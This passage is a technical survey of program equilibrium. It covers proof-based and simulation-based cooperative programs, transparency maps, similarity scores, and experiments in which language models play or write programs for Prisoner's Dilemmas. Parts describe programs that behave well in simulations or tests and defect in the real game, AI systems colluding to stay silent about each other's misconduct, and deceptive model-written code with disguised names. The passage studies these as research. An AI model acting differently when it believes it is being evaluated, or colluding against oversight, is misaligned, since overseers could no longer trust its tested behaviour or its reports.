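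One of the other two proof-based programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". Two CIMCICs cooperate rather than wait for each other, because Löb's theorem again provides the proof they need. CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC for the same reason.

The other is PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to fix what they see as DUPOC's main fault. DUPOC gets 3 by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

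For the second test, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, which means proving that DUPOC's search will fail. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that the defector cooperates, so the proof depends on DUPOC's system being consistent. That system can't prove its own consistency, so Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot run the second test in a stronger system that assumes DUPOC's system is consistent.

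This solution is not available if both tests have the same length limit. Each system can prove, by checking every case, that none of its proofs of up to $n$ symbols leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about $n$ symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that the behavior of a PrudentBot with a length limit depends on whether such short proofs exist. If they don't, it defects against DUPOC, CIMCIC and even its own copies. Oesterheld's result for PrudentBot covers an idealized version with no length limit, so it may not hold for one that somebody could run.

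### Cooperation has to be easy to prove

If a program's code is hard to analyse, DUPOC may defect against it even though the program would cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards players for submitting programs that others can understand. But the difficulty is not always the programmer's fault. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none. It always cooperates with DUPOC, but to prove this, DUPOC would have to prove that the program's search fails. Whether DUPOC can do so within its limit depends on the same unsolved question about consistency.

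It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of some delegates, such as large neural networks (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). If both players rely on such programs, DUPOC will find no proof and defect, even though the players can read each other's code.

The search is also slow, because trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The order can be changed, though, without affecting the argument from Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DUPOC will finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they try is the proof that they cooperate. A player who knows roughly what the other will submit could therefore prepare a proof in advance and have the program check it first.

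Even with perfectly readable programs, the players may not cooperate. It is still an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect, because the best reply to a program that ignores your code is to defect. A player who expects the other to submit a program that always defects neither gains nor loses by submitting DUPOC, which would also defect and get the same payoff of 1.

That gives DUPOC an advantage when players can try different programs over time. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight types of program that could read each other's code, in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. The game had equilibria in which everyone defected, but every simulated population ended up fully cooperative when they assumed that the short proofs don't exist in matches whose outcome depends on the question about consistency. When they assumed the opposite, 95.9%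 did. In some runs only DUPOC survived, but in most it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators. These three types get the same payoff from each other, so DUPOC has no advantage over the other two once the defectors have gone. But a defector could easily invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, whereas none of the eight types earns more against a population of DUPOC than DUPOC itself does.

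## Programs that run each other and act on the result

A program can find out what another program will do by running it instead of searching for a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious strategy is to run the other program on one's own code and copy the action it returns. This works if only one player does it. If the first player publishes such a program and the second then chooses a reply, the second gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit the copying program, the first program starts a copy of the second, which starts a copy of the first, and so on. Each copy must wait for the next to return an action, and there is no last copy, so neither program halts.

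*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with one extra instruction. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the program, called the *$\epsilon$-grounded FairBot*, cooperates without running anything. Otherwise it runs the other player's program and copies the result. A player who submits it is bound by the output of a program that the other player chose.

When two of these programs meet, each copy ends the chain with probability $\epsilon$. The chance that more than $k$ copies run is $(1-\epsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Let $m$ be the average number of copies that run, including the first. The first copy always runs, and with probability $1-\epsilon$ it starts another that is in the same position, so

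$$m = 1 + (1-\epsilon)m, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the average chain has 100 copies, and fewer than one chain in 20,000 goes past 1,000. The last copy cooperates and every copy above it does the same, so both players get 3 however long the chain is.

### How small epsilon has to be

Suppose player 1 submits the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot and player 2 submits some other program, which defects against it with probability $q$. When FairBot runs that program, it gets a separate draw with the same probability of defection. FairBot therefore defects with probability $p = (1-\epsilon)q$, independently of what player 2's program does in the real game. Player 2 expects

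$$3(1-q)(1-p) + 5q(1-p) + qp = 3 + (3\epsilon - 1)q - (1-\epsilon)q^2.$$

A program that always defects has $q = 1$ and gets $1 + 4\epsilon$, which is more than 3 only if $\epsilon$ is above 1/2. But if $q$ is very small, the last term hardly matters, and defecting with probability $q$ gets more than 3 whenever $\epsilon$ is above 1/3. Two of these programs are therefore in equilibrium only if $\epsilon$ is at most 1/3. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, for example, player 2 gets 2.6 by always defecting but about 3.02 by defecting one time in six.

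Occasional defection is harder to deter because defecting gains 2 against a program that cooperates but only 1 against a program that defects, and a player who rarely defects will nearly always do so while the other program is cooperating. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022) uses a version in which the payoff for defecting alone is 4 instead of 5. Defecting then gains 1 in both cases, and the limit is 2/3 for every $q$.

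With a smaller $\epsilon$, FairBot takes longer to run but loses less to defectors. Against a program that always defects, it gets $1-\epsilon$, slightly less than the 1 that DUPOC is guaranteed.

### A repeated game played within one move

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot does the same within a single game. The deepest copy plays the first round, the copy above it responds, and the real program plays the last round, the only one that counts. Oesterheld converts other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way and shows that each program keeps properties of the original strategy.

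This conversion works only for strategies that react to the opponent's last move. A strategy such as "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever" depends on a longer history, which a program would need several simulations to produce. Games with more than two players also require several simulations, and the programs may then never halt. Suppose each of three programs runs both of the others with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise stops at once, and let $h$ be the probability that a program halts. A program that runs the others halts only if both simulations halt, so $h = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)h^2$. When $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, the halting probability is $h = \epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the programs halt one time in nine.

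Sometimes one simulation is enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can run one of the others at random and copy it, because defecting punishes everybody and nobody needs to know who started it. Cooper and colleagues give an example where that isn't so. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, while player 1 acts as a referee who can fine either of them or do nothing. Each action adds the following to the players' payoffs:

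| | Referee | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 2 defects** | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Player 3 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 3 defects** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Referee fines player 2** | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| **Referee fines player 3** | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and the referee fines nobody, everyone gets 6. Player 2 can gain 5 by defecting. If player 3 defects in return, player 2 loses 3, and a fine costs another 3, so deterring player 2 requires both punishments.

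Suppose that player 2's program defects with small probability $q$, and that player 3's program nearly always runs it and copies the result. Both then defect with probability about $q$. If the referee runs one of the two programs at random, it catches each equally often, and its fines cancel out. Player 2 gains $5q$ from defecting and loses $3q$ when player 3 retaliates, for a net gain of $2q$. The referee can't tell from a single simulation whether the program it ran defected first or was retaliating. Checking player 2 more often doesn't help, because the referee's chance of checking player 2 must exceed its chance of checking player 3 by at least two thirds to deter player 2, and the reverse must hold to deter player 3. Fining the player it didn't check fails for similar reasons.

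### Giving every simulation the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a strategy for the repeated game. It then does the following:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below $\epsilon$. This count, $T$, is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If $T$ is 0, play the strategy's opening move.
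3. Otherwise, run every program, including itself, once for each earlier round. For the first round, delete the first $T$ numbers before passing on the list. For the second round, delete $T-1$ numbers, and so on.
4. Give the results to the strategy as a history of $T$ rounds, and play the action it selects.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, so $T$ is 3. If a program deletes three numbers, the list starts with 0.04, and every program that receives it plays its opening move. If it deletes two, the list starts with 0.81, and every program that receives it has one earlier round. Each simulation has fewer earlier rounds than the program that started it, so the process must end.

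Running the programs could still take extremely long, because they keep repeating one another's simulations. With three players and ten earlier rounds, one program would start more than a million runs, only 30 of them different. Cooper and colleagues show that for small $\epsilon$ the average running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse their results. If they do, it is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of $1/\epsilon$.

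The referee can now check the history and fine whoever defected first, while players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects. More generally, each player's expected payoff equals their average payoff in a repeated game that ends with probability $\epsilon$ after each round. This gives a folk theorem. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold them to. Programs that check for exact copies can sustain much the same payoffs, but unlike the programs here, they fail if the code contains an extra space.

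The players still have to agree on a lot in advance, which Oesterheld described as the method's drawback in *49*, a podcast interview with Filan (2026). Programs with slightly different values of $\epsilon$ still halt, but they are no longer playing a common repeated game. The programs also have to treat any use of private random numbers as a possible offence, since a player could otherwise use them to hide an occasional defection. This is awkward for a player who has an innocent reason to be unpredictable, such as choosing a password.

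The players could generate the shared list themselves, without a third party. Each would put a random number in their program, and the programs would combine these numbers to produce the list, much as two players can toss a coin through their commitments. But a finite number can generate only finitely many lists, so there is a largest possible number of rounds. A program that detected it was in the last possible round could safely defect, because no later program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long enough random numbers, exploiting this would take too much computation.

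### A program that knows it is being simulated

Under their algorithm, a program can determine how many rounds came before it but not how many come after, so it can't detect whether it is in the real game. A program that could detect this could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. Against the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot, it would get 5 every time, and FairBot would get 0.

A program can gain by defecting even if it recognizes only some simulations. Suppose it recognizes a fraction $d$ of them, never mistakes the real game for a simulation, and always cooperates when it recognizes one. Otherwise, it defects with a small probability $q$. FairBot then defects with probability $(1-\epsilon)(1-d)q$. The program gains about $2q$ by defecting and loses three times FairBot's probability of defecting. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the program gains overall when $d$ is above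 1/3.

Some arrangements accidentally reveal to an agent whether it is being simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents have no such device, any agent that sees a simulation knows it is real. Its action can no longer influence the other agent, so both defect, whatever the simulation showed. This changes if the simulated agents can watch simulations too, with a small chance each time, for example 1%, that the device shows nothing. An agent that has watched a simulation may then be inside another one, where defecting would earn it nothing and would lead the agents watching it to defect against each other. Both agents can therefore cooperate in equilibrium. But the same threat can enforce unfair arrangements, such as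 one agent accepting exploitation whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10.

### When the random numbers are private

Without a shared list, each program has to pass its own random numbers to the programs it runs. The outputs then show what those programs would have done with its numbers, which may differ from what they do with their own. Two programs that run the same player can therefore get different outputs, and both may differ from what that player does.

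This does no harm in the referee's game because the payoffs are sums, so it doesn't matter whether the two punishments coincide. A player who defects with probability $q$ gains $5q$ and loses at least $6(1-\epsilon)q$, so defecting is a net loss if $\epsilon$ is below 1/6.

In other games, it helps to run a program more than once. Suppose player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and either keeps all 6 or returns 4. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money when it returns 4, player 2 does best to be greedy a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.25 instead of 2. But suppose player 1's program runs it twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it is fair both times. If player 2 is greedy with probability $q$, player 2 now expects

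$$(1-q)^2(2 + 4q) = 2 - 6q^2 + 4q^3,$$

which is never more than 2. The extra run causes no trouble with halting, because player 2's program can simply return the 4 without simulating anyone.

Cooper and colleagues use a third game to prove that simulation has limits however the programs use it. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If any of them defect, up to two defectors, chosen in numerical order, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. A pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Exact-copy programs can sustain 10 each, since any two pirates can limit the third to 9.

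Now consider programs that learn about each other only by running each other, with private random numbers and without refusing to halt as a punishment. Define a program's *depth* as the length of the longest chain of simulations below it, which depends on its random numbers. If a program defects only at depth $t$ or more, other programs can notice this only at depth $t+1$ or more. The proof assumes that the pirates have an equilibrium worth 10 each, and derives a contradiction:

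1. Let $t$ be the largest number for which pirate 1's depth is at least $t$ with probability 3/4 or more. Call that probability $a$, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is at least $t$.
2. The others can't deter this by defecting, since pirate 1 would still get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They both have to hire lawyers.
3. Let $b$ be the probability that pirate 2's depth is at least $t+1$. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 expects $9b + (1-b)(10+4a)$. This is at most 10 only if $b \ge 4a/(4a+1)$, so $b$ must be at least 3/4.
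4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever its depth is at least $t+1$. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's depth must be at least $t+2$ with probability 3/4 or more. But $t$ was the largest number for which this was possible.

Each pirate would have to look further down than the other. It is still an open question exactly which payoffs programs of this kind can sustain.

### Running a program or proving something about it

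To use the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot, a player only needs to be able to run the other program on a chosen input, so it works even with large neural networks, where DUPOC may find no proof.

FairBot also treats two programs alike if they cooperate equally often, however they are written. DUPOC can treat them differently if one program's cooperation is harder to prove.

Simulation can be slow when $\epsilon$ is small. Filan thought it wasteful for two programs to keep calling each other when they will cooperate in the end. Oesterheld suggested that a compiler could recognize a familiar opponent and work out the result of the whole chain of calls without running it. DUPOC's running time doesn't depend on a probability like $\epsilon$, although its search can be very long.

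The two approaches work together. DUPOC's proof can use the fact that FairBot will copy it. When PrudentBot tests how its opponent treats a program that always defects, it has to allow for FairBot's small chance of cooperating.

Neither FairBot nor DUPOC takes advantage of a program that always cooperates. Oesterheld is not sure this is a fault. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. If the first has probability $x$, exploiting it gives an average payoff of at most $5x + (1-x)$, which is less than the 3 from cooperating unless $x$ is at least 1/2.

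### When simulation costs money

So far, simulation has required only running time. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider a player who must decide whether to pay to simulate the other. Alice has $100,000 and may let a company's AI system invest it. If the system cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, the system would defect, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything.

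Suppose Alice can pay 7 to simulate the system in advance and learn exactly what it will do. If she always paid, the company would always cooperate, and she would then do better not to pay. In the equilibrium where they do business, each therefore randomizes so that the other is indifferent between their two options. The company defects with probability 0.07, so simulating saves Alice 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, which is what it costs. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the system without checking, so defecting earns the company 1/6 × 150 = 25 on average, the same as cooperating. Alice's expected payoff is 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, and the company's is 25.

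If the price of simulating falls to 1, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that frequency depends only on the company's payoffs. The company defects less often, with probability 0.01, and Alice's expected gain rises to 23.75. There is still another equilibrium in which the company defects most of the time and Alice walks away without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. But simulation can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people want to start a business together, and one would protect their share of the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first will refuse to start the business. The results assume that the simulated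 AI system can't tell a simulation from reality, which may be harder to ensure as systems become more capable.

Another assumption is that Alice learns the system's actual choice, even if it chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose that she learns only the probabilities. In their version, cooperation gains each side 20, while defection costs Alice 100 and gains the company 100. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any system that cooperates at least five times in six, since her expected gain is then at least zero. The company therefore has no reason to make its system cooperate more often than that, and Alice can't recover what she paid. She stops simulating, and the outcome is the same as if she couldn't simulate at all. Simulation becomes useful again if she can also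 make a safer investment, which gains each side 10 if the system cooperates and costs her only 25 if it defects. She then prefers the full investment only if the system cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate she expects to gain about 5.9, which more than covers a simulation that costs 2.

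## Delegates that can be only partly inspected

The programs discussed so far could read each other's code or run it. Players often know much less. One company may be able to send questions to another's AI system without seeing how it works, or may know only who developed it. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the code of the one it faces.

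A *transparency map* assigns a distribution to each program the other player might submit, and a player's program receives that distribution. If the map always gives the true program probability 1, the setup reduces to the one in which players read each other's code. If it gives the same distribution whatever the other player submits, it reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

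DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, needs a new rule for this kind of input. Duclaux and colleagues give it a *caution level* between 0 and 1. For each program with positive probability, the cautious version searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if its input specified exactly which program it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

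Suppose there are three possible opponents, and the transparency map is as follows:

| Actual opponent | Probability of a copy | Of a program that always cooperates | Of a program that always defects | Total for provable cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy of cautious DUPOC** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defects** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

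With a caution level of 0.7, the program cooperates with the first two opponents and defects against the third. Two players who both submit it get 3 each, and a player who switches to the program that always defects gets 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. With a caution level of 0.9, it defects against everyone, including its own copies. With a caution level of 0.5, it cooperates with everyone, so a player who submits the program that always defects gets 5 and the other gets 0.

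Unlike the original DUPOC, the cautious version is therefore exploitable. Its proofs are just as sound, but they are about programs the opponent might be, and the actual opponent may not be one of them. They also cover only what those programs would do if their input specified the opponent exactly. A very cautious program could pass this test and still defect in the real game, where its input is only a distribution over possible opponents.

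### Programs that look the same

A transparency map can reveal a lot about a program and still not support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other program but takes any action they like. This must be possible whatever program they start with and whatever distribution it receives. If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither randomizes, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

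1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let $x$ be player 1's best reply to $a_2$.
2. Player 1 could submit a program that plays $x$ and looks the same to player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same distribution as before, so it would still play $a_2$. Player 1 would get the payoff of $x$ against $a_2$.
4. In equilibrium this switch can't be a gain, so $a_1$ must already be a best reply to $a_2$. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two actions are an equilibrium of the original game.
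5. Conversely, take any equilibrium of the original game and two programs that play its actions whatever they receive. Neither program reacts to a change in the other, so neither player can gain by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs must therefore defect. This holds even if only one player can deviate undetectably, because that player's program will defect in any such equilibrium, and the other player's best response is to defect too.

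Passing a fixed set of tests doesn't show how a program will act on other inputs. Suppose player 2's program cooperates with any program that has cooperated on 1,000 test inputs, and player 1 knows those inputs. Player 1 can submit a program that contains the list, cooperates on every input in it and defects on all others. Adding another 1,000 tests doesn't help if the input in the real game is still not on the list. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter a player only if the player's program can't tell real inputs from test inputs, which is also why it matters whether AI systems can recognize an evaluation.

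A single test of a delegate can be enough if the test input and the real input come from the same source and nobody can predict either one. The $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot relies on such a test when it runs the other program and copies the result.

### How much do the programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation among the eight types of program from their earlier simulations. Two of these each have a fixed action, two are DUPOC and CUPOD, and four decide by running the opponent against simple programs, such as one that always defects. They gave each type a caution level. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1.

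Their transparency maps give more probability to programs that resemble the true one. If the true program is $\pi$, the probability of another program $\pi'$ is proportional to

$$e^{-d(\pi,\pi')/T},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two programs and a larger $T$ makes the distribution vaguer. They used two measures of distance. One counts the opponents against which the two programs act differently. The other counts the edits that would turn one program's code into the other's, as a fraction of the size of the larger program.

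To compare the two measures, they calculated a *transparency level*, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that a single draw from the distribution removes on average. A level of 0 reveals nothing and a level of 1 identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, a level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three. They raised the level in steps of 0.01, found all the equilibria at each step, and again simulated how populations of the eight types would change. The lowest levels at which full cooperation was an equilibrium were:

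| Caution level | Distance based on behaviour | Distance based on code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. The same was true at the other caution levels, even though mutual defection always remained an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

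These results assume that the short consistency proofs discussed earlier don't exist. If they do, cautious programs can also cooperate fully at some low levels of transparency, with gaps in between where they can't.

The thresholds depend heavily on the rule the programs follow. In these maps, the true program always has the highest probability, so a program that picked the likeliest candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency level above zero. The experiments therefore show how much information this rule requires, which may be far more than cooperation requires in general. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency can ever remove a cooperative equilibrium.

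The main worry is too much cooperation. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, both might gain by staying silent, so whoever designs the arrangement would want to keep transparency below the threshold that makes such cooperation possible.

### One number for similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, give each program only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. The number could come from a mediator, or from evidence that the same code base produced both programs.

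In one example, a player who defects alone gets 4 instead of the usual 5. Each player chooses a threshold for their program. The program receives the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the programs always cooperate and the players get 3 each.

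Now suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to $1 - \delta$ in order to defect more often. This also makes the two programs look more different by $\delta$. Player 2's program now defects with probability $\delta$, and player 1's with probability $2\delta$. With these payoffs, defecting always gains a player 1, and the other player's defection always costs them 3. Player 1 therefore gets

$$3 + 2\delta - 3\delta = 3 - \delta,$$

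which is less than before. With the usual payoff of 5 for defecting alone, player 1 would get $3 + \delta - 2\delta^2$, so a small reduction would pay. To prevent that, the measure would have to be at least twice as sensitive to the difference between the thresholds.

Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium, so the players still need to settle on the same one. They can instead both choose thresholds of zero or less and always defect.

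Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. With a suitable measure of difference, two programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the other can hold them to. But their proof uses a measure that is 0 if the programs are exactly the intended ones and 1 otherwise, which is close to checking for matching text. They get a more useful result for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. If copies always look the most alike, the measure is symmetric between the players, and a large difference gives little information about the other program, then the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This avoids the very unequal agreements that programs checking for exact copies can sustain.

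They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. They trained the two networks in each pair alternately, each to respond as well as possible to the other. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended close to mutual defection. They trained another 28 pairs in two stages, first to do well against copies of themselves and against random networks, and then against each other as before. Of these, 26 ended up partly cooperative, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly unlearned part of this in the second. Cooperating with similar programs is the best response to another program that does the same, but a network is unlikely to find this behaviour by chance.

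### When language models see a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had them choose an action in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had not committed to a rule in advance, but a user who delegates to a model is bound by its choice, much like someone who has committed in advance to act on its output.

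Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

Some of the models treated the score as the probability that the other model would choose as they did, and most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect. On those two assumptions, cooperating is the better choice in this game at any score above 50%. Others, including GPT 5.4 mini, reasoned that their choice could not affect the other model's choice, so defecting was better even at 100%. This is the same as the main dispute about Newcomb's problem, and a principal can't count on its delegate to take a particular side.

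Most models' choices also depended little on where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt attributed the score to random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated such scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models that cooperate based on such scores are easy to exploit, because a program's score on coin tosses doesn't depend on how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player can submit a program that defects without changing the score. This deviation is undetectable, so the right response is to ignore the score.

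Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores by having five models answer the same questions. When the scores came from tests of moral judgement or personality, the models mostly cooperated and gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added. The models nearly always defected when the scores came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which they often disagreed. But when each model read the other's answers and explanations and rated how similar the other was, the ratings were high even on that exam, because similar explanations persuaded the models even when the answers differed. The models then cooperated much more.

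Kundu and colleagues compared these results with those of other ways of getting language models to cooperate, which *CoopEval* (2026) had tested. Scores from the moral and personality tests came second, behind contracts that let players make payments depending on their actions and slightly ahead of handing control to a mediator.

### Programs that language models write and read

A player who can see all of a program's code may still misunderstand it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often give away the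 strategy. It was right 84.2% of the time when they had scrambled every other name as well. The 85 programs that use random numbers were harder for the models to predict.

These are 2025 models, so current ones may well read code better. But the question was also easy for this purpose, because the answer is "yes" both for a program that always cooperates and for one that punishes defection. A player who wants to exploit the other side needs to tell the two apart.

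In a second experiment, one language model, Kimi K2, wrote the programs for both players. It received one of three instructions for each player: to maximize its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where that would help. Each game had ten stages. At each stage, the model read the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new program could also read the opponent's current code while running. The two programs then played ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times in two different games.

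One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

All three kinds of writer generally scored highest against cooperative writers. Selfish and deceptive writers exploited the cooperative ones to some extent, but the deceptive writers did not score much higher than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population that began with equal shares of each kind. In the Coin Game, the selfish writers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative writers was stable, and so was a population of deceptive writers.

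It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from reading code. The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which sustains cooperation over repeated rounds without any transparency. The same problem affects a smaller test in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar ones. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, but they played 20 rounds, and the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would be a better test.

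A principal whose delegate is too complicated to inspect could still use such programs, by having a language model write a short one and submitting it in the delegate's place. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, found that programs written by language models could compete with established methods for learning to play games while remaining readable.

The writer can try to mislead readers, though. In one Coin Game, a deceptive writer planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to give the functions harmless names and describe the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished code did use bland names, but anyone who followed its logic could see that it simulated the opponent. Scrambling every name lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only about four percentage points, so this kind of disguise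 may not fool a capable reader for long.

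## Following one of many advisers

A principal that cannot inspect its delegates can still judge them by their results and shift towards the ones that do well. Computer scientists study this as *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, $N$ advisers each recommend an action, and the learner follows one of them. It then finds out the loss, between 0 and 1, that each recommendation would have led to. The advisers can be people, programs or fixed rules, and the learner need not know how any of them works. The learner commits in advance to a rule for choosing among them.

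The usual measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser. The learner finds out only at the end which adviser was best.

### Hedge

Always following the adviser with the best record so far can go badly wrong. Suppose there are two advisers, and in every round the one that the learner follows loses 1 while the other loses nothing. After 1,000 rounds the learner has lost 1,000. The two advisers have lost 1,000 between them, so the better one has lost at most 500. An opponent can do this to any learner whose choices are predictable. *Hedge*, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, therefore chooses at random:

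1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Follow one adviser, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2.

An adviser's weight shrinks exponentially with its total loss. If $\eta$ is 0.1, an adviser whose total loss is 20 higher than another's has about 14% of the other's weight.

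After $T$ rounds, the learner's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to drop bad advisers. A high one makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives a bound of

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

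With 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds, that is about 34 units of loss, or 0.034 per round. With a million advisers, it is still only about 83 units.

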